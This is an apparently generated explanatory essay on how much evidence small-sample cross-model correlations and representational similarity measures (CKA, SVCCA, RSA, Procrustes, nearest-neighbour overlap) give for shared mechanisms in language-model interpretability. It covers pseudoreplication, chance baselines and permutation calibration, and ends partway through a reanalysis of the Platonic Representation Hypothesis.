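# How much evidence small-sample cross-model correlations give for shared mechanisms in interpretability

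## What is being correlated when models are said to share a mechanism?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Most current work concerns language models, the systems behind chat assistants. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. A model's representation of an input is the pattern of activations it produces for that input, usually taken at one layer. This is typically a list of several thousand numbers, and a person can't tell what it means just by looking at it.

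A mechanism is more than a representation, since it consists of the internal parts and steps that cause a model to behave in a given way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes mechanisms in terms of circuits, which are small parts of the network's graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. One well-known circuit, the induction circuit, continues repeated text. It combines two attention heads, components that move information from one token position to another. The previous-token head passes each token's identity to the next position. The induction head uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" occurred on page one, the circuit makes "Dalloway" a likely continuation the next time "Mrs"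 appears.

Researchers usually work out a circuit like this in one model or a few, and hope that it holds for others. This hope is called the universality hypothesis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it as "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a feature is a neuron, or a combination of neurons, that responds to some property of the input. Their main example was a neuron that responds to curves at a particular angle, found in four image-recognition networks of different design. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also thought that circuits research could continue if the hypothesis were false, though it would then have to concentrate on a handful of important models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) is more pessimistic, and says the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed if every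 network could develop its own procedures. That seems too strong, since a circuit in one widely used model is worth knowing even if it occurs nowhere else, but it does explain why people want the hypothesis to be true.

The universality hypothesis has since split into two versions. Weak universality, as Barez and colleagues call it, holds that models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently. They count recurring attention patterns, features and circuits as evidence for it. Strong universality holds that the representations themselves converge. The evidence for it is weaker and comes mostly from similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile. Much of the literature still treats universality as a single yes-or-no question, a practice *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticizes, and very often answers it with a correlation.

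### Prompts, neurons and models as data points

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a list of paired values. Its meaning depends on what each pair belongs to, which statisticians call the unit of analysis. Papers on shared mechanisms report correlations over at least three different units.

Suppose a researcher runs eight language models, each with 32 layers, on the same 1,000 prompts and stores every model's representation of each prompt at each layer. This produces 256,000 representations, which looks like a lot of evidence.

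Suppose the researcher wants to know whether models A and B react alike at layer 16. Each of the 1,000 prompts gives one data point, which pairs a value from A with a value from B, such as the activity of a chosen neuron in each. Comparing whole representations requires a special formula. A high correlation supports a conclusion about A and B on prompts of that sort, but not about the other six models, let alone models outside the study.

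The researcher may instead want to know whether the neurons in A have counterparts in B. There is no reason to expect neuron 7 in one model to correspond to neuron 7 in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes this point about attention heads, whose numbering within a layer is arbitrary. *What, Where, and How* notes that the same is true of the features found by sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of more readable features. The researcher therefore has to search for matches. For each neuron in A, a program finds the neuron in B whose activity correlates best with it over the 1,000 prompts, and the paper reports the average of these best correlations. The unit is now the neuron, and searching thousands of them for the best match will also produce some high correlations by chance. Even a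 high correlation that isn't due to chance may not mean that two neurons detect the same feature. Olah and colleagues warned that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate highly and still be importantly different features.

The remaining use of correlation is cross-model correlation, in which each model contributes one data point. Claims about models in general depend on this use. For example, in a test of whether models with more previous-token heads copy repeated text more accurately, each data point consists of one model's head count and accuracy score. The study has eight models, so it has eight data points. The 256,000 stored representations can make those points more precise but cannot increase their number.

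| Question | One data point is | Data points in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Do A and B react alike to the same prompts at layer 16? | a prompt | 1,000 |
| Do the neurons in A's layer 16 have counterparts in B's? | a neuron | 4,096, if the layer has that many |
| Do models with more previous-token heads copy better? | a model | 8 |

Plotting pairs of models or individual layers can make a sample of eight models look larger than it is. Eight models form 28 pairs, so a paper can plot 28 points, but each model appears in seven of them, and one unusual model will shift all seven. Plotting each layer of each model gives 256 points, but these aren't independent either. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total from the layer before, so neighbouring layers resemble each other by construction.

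Trott's own experiment shows how much the counts can differ in practice. He measured attention to the previous token in Pythia, a set of openly released language models, using four model sizes, nine training runs per size with different random starting points, and 16 moments during training. A single smooth curve over training time accounted for 95% of the variance across the 576 measurements. But the measurements come from only 36 training runs, all from one project and using the same training data, so they show this striking regularity only for Pythia.

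### The statistics, on eight invented models

Here are made-up results for the question about copying, with accuracy as the percentage of the 1,000 prompts that each model continued correctly.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Copying accuracy (%) | 52 | 50 | 58 | 55 | 61 | 54 | 63 | 59 |

Pearson's correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how near the points lie to a straight line. The calculation multiplies each model's difference from the average head count (4.5) by its difference from the average accuracy (56.5), then adds up the products to get 54. The squared differences add up to 42 for heads and 142 for accuracy, and dividing 54 by √(42 × 142) gives *r* = 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation on ranks (lowest, second lowest and so on)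 instead of raw values, so it measures whether the two quantities rise together, in a straight line or not. Here it is 0.71. The two coefficients can differ when one model is extreme. If H had 80 such heads instead of 8, the ranks and Spearman's coefficient would not change, but Pearson's would drop to 0.28.

The usual way to assess a correlation such as 0.70 starts from a null hypothesis, here that head count and accuracy are not associated in the wider population of models from which these eight came. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. For these eight models it is 0.054, just above the customary 0.05 threshold for significance. This does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 5.4% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes it is true. Nor does missing the threshold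 show that there is no association. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists both misreadings among 25 common ones. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that such errors persist even among people with advanced statistical training.

A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It is the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with the data. The method used to calculate it produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time when its assumptions hold. For *r* = 0.70 over eight models, the usual approximation gives an interval from −0.01 to 0.94, which runs from no relation to a nearly perfect one. The same *r* over 1,000 independent points would give an interval from 0.67 to 0.73.

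Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, a study of eight models would reach significance only about one time in four.

All these calculations assume that the models are independent draws from some population. Trott points out that nobody has said what a representative sample of language models would be, which leaves the population undefined. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it, not just the null hypothesis, so a tiny p-value may only mean that another assumption, such as this one, was wrong.

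### Many prompts from few models

The researcher could also analyse the same invented data with one row per answer instead of one row per model. The spreadsheet would then have 8,000 rows, each recording whether the answer was right and the head count of the model that produced it. The correlation would fall to 0.06 because single answers are noisy. The p-value would also fall, from 0.054 to about one in ten million, even though the researcher had collected no new data.

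This error is called pseudoreplication, which Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In his example, two rats are measured ten times each, and the true population average is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true value, and a p-value of 0.00000027 when tested against it. Averaging within each rat first and analysing the two averages gives an interval of −46 to 119 and a p-value of 0.287. The second analysis is correct even though its result is nearly useless, because two rats provide almost no information about rats in general. Further measurements on the same two rats would only make the estimates for those two more precise.

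The error from ignoring clustering grows with the number of measurements per subject. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, cites a formula from survey sampling in which clustering multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. With 1,000 prompts per model, a ρ of just 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 11, so a standard error calculated without accounting for clustering is too small by a factor of more than three.

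Biologists have known about pseudoreplication for decades and still run into it. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring, and found pseudoreplication in 46% of them. The mistake is even easier to make in research on language models, because generating another thousand outputs costs almost nothing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who analyses 1,000 completions from one model as though they were 1,000 participants.

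The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the single response that the researcher records from the entity that the researcher independently sampled or manipulated. That entity is the model in a comparison of several models, and the prompt condition in a study of how one model reacts to different prompts. Treating 1,000 responses as 1,000 data points is therefore fine when the conclusion concerns models A and B and the prompts are themselves independent, but not when the conclusion is about "language models" in general. Lin advises treating model-level results from fewer than five models as essentially descriptive. For panels of 11 to 20 models, *GYROval* still puts the false-positive rate of nominal 5% tests at 8 to 12%, even with a correction for clustering.

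Some papers state their unit of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the number of both rows and independent units for its measurements. In one case, 670 rows represent only 52 independent units.

Even counting one row per model may overstate the number of independent observations. Many models belong to a model family, a group from one developer or project that shares architecture, training data or tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that language models are not mutually independent systems. The eight models in the invented study therefore provide at most eight independent observations.

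### Similar representations, a shared trend, the same steps

The phrase "these models share a mechanism" can mean any of three things, and a paper can establish one while its title claims another.

One claim is that two models have similar representations, meaning that model B treats inputs as alike when model A does. A researcher can support this for a given pair of models with enough prompts. Similar representations do not guarantee similar computation, since a model may hold information that plays no part in the behaviour under study. Representations that look different do not guarantee different computation either. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that two training runs can learn the same features along different directions, so that the features match only after one model's activation space is rotated. A researcher who compared the raw directions would wrongly conclude that the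 runs had learned different things.

Another claim is that two properties vary together across a set of models, as head count and copying accuracy do in the invented table. The sample size for this claim is just the number of models. The correlation may also have a cause outside the proposed mechanism. In Trott's experiment, the larger Pythia models developed attention to the previous token earlier and more strongly. Larger models also tend to be better at most tasks, so size alone could produce a fairly strong correlation between previous-token heads and nearly any skill.

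Readers usually conclude that the models produce the behaviour by the same kind of internal steps. The meaning of "the same" is disputed, and Trott lists five respects in which two circuits might correspond. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an essay on the experiment, he writes of his own data that measuring where a head directs its attention does not identify the head's function. Identifying the function would take a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes the head's activity and observes whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

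## How do researchers compare the insides of two models?

Researchers can't meaningfully compare two models by matching neurons by number, such as the first neuron in model A's layer 16 with the first in model B's, because the numbering is arbitrary. If a programmer swaps two neurons in a trained model, together with all the weights (the connection strengths learned in training) that lead into and out of them, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. Layers in different models also often differ in width, the number of values they output, so their neurons can't all be paired. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) studied eight language models of broadly similar size, whose widths ranged from 3,072 to 5,120.

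Researchers get around this by running both models on the same inputs. Each model's activations at the chosen layer form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. X is model A's table and Y is model B's, each with the column averages subtracted. Matching rows of X and Y come from the same input, but their columns have no known relation. A similarity measure computes one number from the two tables. Reordering the columns changes none of the scores described below. The measures differ in which other changes to a table leave the score unchanged, known as their invariances, and a high score means something different for each.

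### Five measures for whole layers

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a search for matching directions, where a direction is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons. The procedure finds the direction in A and the direction in B whose values over the inputs correlate most highly, and records that correlation as ρ₁. It then finds the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, added a filter before this search. A singular value decomposition lists each table's directions from most to least variable, and the researcher keeps only enough of them to account for 99% of the variance, on the grounds that the rest is mostly noise. If the smaller set contains *m* directions, the score is

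(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / *m*

A score near 1 means that a linear formula can predict the main activity of one layer from that of the other. Plain CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of the activations, such as a rotation or a stretch by different amounts in different directions. One argument for this property is that the next layer's weights could undo any such transformation and leave the model's output unchanged.

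Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure with this invariance can't tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. In the invented study from the previous section, with 1,000 prompts and 4,096 neurons, plain CCA would give practically every pair of layers a perfect score. The filter in SVCCA reduces this problem by discarding directions. They also argued that a measure should account for how much the activations vary along each direction. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar high-variance directions, and a measure that ignores variance misses this.

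Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching directions altogether. It comes from neuroscience, where the matching problem is worse. Pairing small regions of one person's brain scan with those of another, or with the units of a computer model, is difficult and, according to *Representational geometry*, generally requires a separate experimental data set. In RSA the researcher instead measures the distance between every two inputs within A, does the same within B, and correlates the two lists of distances:

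RSA = correlation(distances in A, distances in B)

A high score means that pairs of inputs which are far apart in A tend to be far apart in B. With ordinary straight-line distances, rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly doesn't affect the score. A Spearman correlation is also unaffected by any other change that keeps the distances in the same order. A thousand prompts produce 499,500 distances, but like the pairs of models discussed earlier, these aren't independent. RSA can also compare a model's representations with other kinds of data. Schiekiera and colleagues used it to compare the distances between nouns inside a model with the distances implied by the same model's answers in word-association tasks.

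Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), whose most common version is linear CKA. For each pair of inputs, the researcher multiplies the two activation patterns neuron by neuron and adds up the products. The result, called a dot product, is large when the two patterns point the same way and are both strong. CKA measures how well A's table of dot products agrees with B's. The same number comes from a shorter formula:

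CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX pairs a neuron in B with a neuron in A and is the product of their activations, summed over all inputs. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a model's activations or scaling them all equally doesn't change the score, but stretching one direction more than another does. High-variance directions count for much more than low-variance ones, so a score near 1 means that the two models represent the largest differences between inputs similarly.

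The Procrustes distance is older and more geometrical. After scaling both tables to the same overall size, the researcher rotates (and if necessary reflects) B's cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to A's, and then measures the remaining gap:

squared distance = the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖² over all rotations and reflections Q

This basic version needs layers of equal width. It is a distance, so a low value means the layers are similar. When both tables are scaled to size 1, the squared distance ranges from 0 (a perfect fit) to 2.

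Mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs each model places close together. For each input, the researcher lists the *k* nearest other inputs in A and the *k* nearest in B, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by *k*. The score is the average of these fractions. It is 1 when every input has the same *k* nearest neighbours in both models, even if the models arrange distant inputs differently. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) relies on this measure to reassess the proposal that models converge on one representation as they grow.

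### Four sentences on which the measures disagree

Suppose that the chosen layer has two neurons in each model, and that four sentences produce these activations:

| Sentence | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The cats sleep | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| The dog sleeps | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| The dogs sleep | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

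In both models, neuron 1 depends on the animal and neuron 2 on whether the noun is singular or plural. But model A separates the animals widely and singular from plural only slightly, while model B does the reverse.

The animal direction accounts for 90% of A's variance, so SVCCA has to keep both directions to reach 99%, and it has to keep both for B as well. A's neuron 1 is exactly three times B's neuron 1, and B's neuron 2 is exactly three times A's neuron 2, so ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 1. The SVCCA score is therefore 1, the highest possible.

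Linear CKA uses the products of pairs of neurons' activations, summed over the four sentences. The sum is 12 for A's neuron 1 with B's neuron 1, 12 for the two second neurons, and 0 for the mixed pairings, so ‖YᵀX‖² is 12² + 12² = 288. Within A, the sum is 36 for neuron 1 with itself, 4 for neuron 2 with itself, and 0 for the mixed pairing, so ‖XᵀX‖ is √(36² + 4²) = √1312. B has the same sums with the 36 and 4 swapped, so ‖YᵀY‖ is also √1312. The CKA score is ‖YᵀX‖² divided by the product of ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖, which is 288 / 1312, or about 0.22.

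| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 1.00 | Each neuron in A is a rescaled copy of one in B |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.50 | The models agree on which sentences are furthest apart but not on which are closest |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | Most of A's variance concerns the animal, and most of B's concerns number |
| Procrustes, squared distance (0 to 2) | 0.80 | B's rectangle of points fits A's only with some sentences at the wrong corners |
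| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | 0.00 | The nearest sentence to "The cat sleeps" is "The cats sleep" in A and "The dog sleeps" in B |

All five calculations are correct, and the right one to use depends on the claim. SVCCA is right for the claim that both models hold the same information about these sentences, while the nearest-neighbour score is right for the claim that they represent the same sentences as most alike.

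Settings matter as much as the choice of measure. If the researcher keeps 85% of the variance instead of 99%, SVCCA retains only the animal direction in A and only the number direction in B. These are uncorrelated, so the score falls from 1 to 0. If *k* is 2 instead of 1, the nearest-neighbour score rises from 0 to 1. Using only four inputs exaggerates the effect, but it also occurs in real networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks of identical design from different random starting points, then matched each layer to the most similar layer in another network. With a nonlinear version of CKA, the match was the corresponding layer between 80.6% and 99.3% of the time, depending on a single setting.

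### Which measure is right for real networks?

In that test, linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, and SVCCA only 10 to 15% of the time. This result was a strong reason to prefer CKA. But when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, every measure did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was slightly better than linear CKA. The test also doesn't show whether a measure can detect damage.

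Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how much information BERT, an early language model, could lose before similarity measures registered a large change. They deleted directions from the last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, until the damaged representation was further from the original than the representation from a second training run was. Measured by CKA, it reached that point only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. The accuracy of a simple classifier that read a sentence's sentiment from the layer had by then fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Measured by Procrustes distance, it reached that point at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. Measured by a weighted version of CCA, it did so at about 55%, when accuracy was still 75%.

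That weighted CCA had the opposite fault, placing layer 7 of one training run further from layer 7 of another run than from any other layer of its own run. So with the same activations, a researcher will tend to conclude that two training runs of BERT learn similar representations when using CKA, but not when using weighted CCA.

Ding and colleagues then scored the measures by how well they tracked differences in how the representations performed, such as how accurately a classifier could extract grammatical or other information from them. The Procrustes distance did consistently well and is probably the best default of the measures they tried. But the ranking depends on which kinds of performance they tested, and none of the measures did statistically better than chance on one difficult set of models.

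### Matching single neurons

A score for a whole layer can't show which neuron in B corresponds to a given neuron in A, but a restricted version of a whole-layer measure can. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a version of Procrustes that only allows reordering the neurons, so each neuron in one model gets exactly one partner in the other. Interpretability researchers more often use the search described earlier, which picks each neuron's best match separately.

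The standard example is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), a study of small models that are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers took five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four copies and averaged the four values. They then subtracted the average they got after replacing each other copy's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. They called a neuron universal if this difference, its excess correlation, was above 0.5, but said that no threshold is principled.

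Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% for a small Pythia model and 4.16% for the smallest GPT-2. Some of the universal neurons were easy to interpret, such as those that responded to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and grew more numerous, and over 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at the next. Disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse, which shows that they matter to each model but doesn't show that a matched pair has the same function in both.

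These shares are low even though changing the seed is about the smallest change one can make to a model. But the other 95% or more of the neurons don't necessarily compute different things, because features can match after a rotation even if single neurons don't. Raghu and colleagues compared two small networks trained on the same task and found that their most active neurons looked unrelated but their top SVCCA directions were almost identical, a similarity that counting matching neurons would have missed. In an image-recognition network, 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons in a layer.

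### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

If the meaningful units are directions rather than neurons, it makes sense to find the directions first and then match them. To find these directions, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are small, separate networks that rebuild each activation pattern as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature contributes a fixed direction to the sum.

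When two autoencoders are trained on the same layer of the same model, a researcher can compare their feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. This doesn't work between different models, because a direction in one model's activations has no counterpart in the other's without a mapping between them. Researchers can instead correlate the features' activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang and others (2025) that identified corresponding features in language models of different architectures.

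All this assumes that the autoencoder finds features belonging to the model, so that a second autoencoder trained on the same model would find them too. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared individual features and found much less agreement. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of a small Pythia model. The data and its order were the same, and only the starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a unique feature in the other to maximize the average similarity of the pairs.

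Each feature has one set of weights for detecting it and another for writing its direction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both sets of weights matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features qualified. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the share was 30%. Across nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had good interpretations, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

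They also noted that earlier studies had found more than 90% of features shared, but with smaller autoencoders that enforced sparsity differently. Their own tests confirmed that both differences matter, so the 42% figure reflects the type of autoencoder as well as Pythia.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The 75% average and Paulo and Belrose's 42% both estimate the share of features that two runs have in common, but the experiments used different models, autoencoder sizes and matching rules. More training didn't eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8%.

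The unstable features were mostly rare, often responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and contributed little to the model's predictions. Although they seldom reappeared individually, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe points in a plane equally well, and different runs learned different sets. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature. Where it does, two runs can learn different individual features that occupy the same space, so matching features one at a time understates what the runs have in common.

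If two autoencoders trained on the same model share 42% of their features, a 40% match between models A and B may be close to the most the method could have found. Without the same-model figure, a reader can't tell whether the unmatched features come from differences between the models or from chance variation in training the autoencoders.

### What "similar" leaves out

The claim that models A and B have similar representations at layer 16 has no definite meaning until researchers specify the measure, its settings and the inputs. They often choose the measure by custom. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with controlled amounts of shared training data. They reported CKA in their main results because it is widely used, and put other measures in an appendix. This makes their results easy to compare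 with other papers, but wide use doesn't make CKA the right measure for a claim about mechanisms. The directions that drive a particular behaviour may have low variance, and Ding and colleagues' deletions show that CKA can stay high when information is removed from low-variance directions.

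## What similarity score does chance alone produce?

A similarity measure's null baseline is the average score it gives when two models share nothing. For several popular measures, this baseline is far from zero. CKA, for example, runs from 0 to 1, but if two layers are each 4,096 neurons wide and are compared on 1,024 inputs, a score of 0.8 is about what two tables of unrelated random numbers of the same size would get.

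### Chance scores in wide layers

The chance baseline of linear CKA follows from its formula, ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖). Suppose X and Y each have *n* rows (inputs) and *d* columns (neurons), and every entry is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Each entry of YᵀX is the sum of *n* products of unrelated numbers. The positive and negative products tend to cancel, so the sum averages 0, but its square averages *n*. There are *d*² entries, so the numerator is about *nd*².

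In XᵀX, *d* entries pair a neuron with itself. Each is about *n*, so their squares add up to *dn*². The other entries, roughly *d*² of them, pair different neurons, and their squares add up to about *d*²*n*. This makes ‖XᵀX‖² about *dn*(*n* + *d*). The same holds for Y, so the bottom of the fraction is also about *dn*(*n* + *d*), and

CKA of unrelated data ≈ *nd*² / [*dn*(*n* + *d*)] = *d* / (*n* + *d*)

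The baseline is 0.5 when the layers have as many neurons as there are inputs. Lowering it to 0.05 for layers 4,096 neurons wide would take about 78,000 inputs. Gröger and colleagues prove the result for the numerator and conclude that the baseline grows roughly as *d*/*n*, which agrees with this formula when inputs far outnumber neurons.

The reason is easier to see when CKA is described as the agreement between two tables of dot products, one for each model. In a wide layer, random activation patterns are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two different inputs is small compared with that of an input with itself. Both tables therefore have large values along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. CKA counts this shared pattern as agreement, although it only reflects each input's similarity to itself.

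Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If the models are unrelated, B's list of an input's *k* nearest neighbours is a random choice of *k* from the other *n* − 1 inputs. Each input on A's list then has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being on B's, so the average overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1). For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024 this is about 0.01, whatever the models' width. But with only four inputs, as in the sentence comparison earlier, chance would give 0.33 for *k* = 1 and 0.67 for *k* = 2.

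Width also inflates CKA when two models do share something. Suppose that each neuron in A correlates at 0.5 with one partner in B and with no other neuron. With unlimited inputs the CKA score would be 0.25, but with 1,024 inputs it is much higher:

| Width of both layers | CKA, unrelated | CKA, true value 0.25 | Neighbour overlap, unrelated (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
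| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

A researcher who plotted the middle columns against model size would see convergence, but the true similarity is the same in every row.

These figures assume that variance is spread evenly over all of a layer's directions. In real layers a few directions usually dominate, so the effective width is smaller than the number of neurons and the baseline is lower than the formula gives. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the chance score for Procrustes similarity also rose with width, a weighted version of CCA approached its maximum once there were as many neurons as inputs, and RSA stayed near zero. CKA was inflated by about the same amount when they replaced Gaussian noise with distributions that produce more extreme values.

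### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of model A corresponds to which layer of model B, so they often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,600 chance scores will be well above their average.

With *k* = 10 and 1,024 inputs, neighbour-overlap scores produced by chance average 0.0098, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.001. An unrelated pair of layers would exceed 0.011 only about 5% of the time. But if the 1,600 scores were independent, around 80 would exceed 0.011, and the highest would typically be about 0.013. A researcher who compared the highest score with the single-pair threshold of 0.011 would nearly always report a match between unrelated models.

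Real layers resemble their neighbours, so 1,600 pairs amount to fewer independent attempts. Selection still inflates the score, and it favours deep models because they have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected inflation grows slowly, no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. With a thousand inputs or more, selection adds little to a raw CKA score compared with width. It distorts a significance test much more, because the test checks whether a score exceeds a threshold that chance scores seldom reach.

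### Calibration by shuffling the inputs

A formula for the baseline would have to take account of the measure, the distribution of the activations and every preprocessing step. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate it from the data with a permutation test. For two models and any measure with a maximum of 1, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. This is the observed result, *T*.
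2. Shuffle the rows of B's tables, using the same shuffle for all of B's layers. A's activations for one input now sit beside B's activations for another.
3. Recompute every layer pair's score and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The researchers used 200 to 500 shuffles.
5. Put the observed result and the shuffled results in order and find the threshold τ, the value 95% of the way up. With 500 shuffles there are 501 results, and τ is the 476th from the bottom.
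6. Report (*T* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *T* is below τ.

The p-value is the share of the 501 results that are at least as high as the observed one, counting the observed one. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/501, or about 0.002.

Shuffling breaks the link between each row of A and the matching row of B but leaves each model's width and internal geometry unchanged, so any similarity that remains is due to chance. In the table above, τ would be close to 0.80 for layers 4,096 wide, so a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, which is the true value.

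In step 3, the shuffled data must go through the same search over layer pairs as the real data, so that the best real score is compared with the best scores that chance produces. Calibrating each pair separately and then reporting the best calibrated score isn't enough, because a 5% threshold lets through about 5% of unrelated pairs, and choosing the best score selects from those. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with simulated models of 2 to 128 unrelated layers. The best raw score rose with the number of layers, and so did the best score after separate calibration, but calibrating the maximum itself removed the trend. Using the same shuffle for all layers also matters, because it preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers and so gives the search over shuffled data as many effective attempts as the original search.

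Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a researcher writes 1,000 prompts by filling in 20 templates, both models will probably group the prompts by template, and shuffling across all the prompts will destroy that grouping and make almost any score look significant. Shuffling only within templates avoids this. Compute time is not a good reason to skip calibration, since 200 shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

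### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

The best-known claim researchers have applied this correction to is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable, even if one model learns from text and another from images. One piece of evidence was that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

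To reproduce the comparison, Gröger and colleagues took 1,024 images with matching text from Wikipedia. Each language model processed the texts, and each vision model processed the images. The models, all now old, came from three language families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and five vision families, and formed 204 vision-language pairs. For each pair, they reported the highest score over all layer pairs, as Huh and others had.

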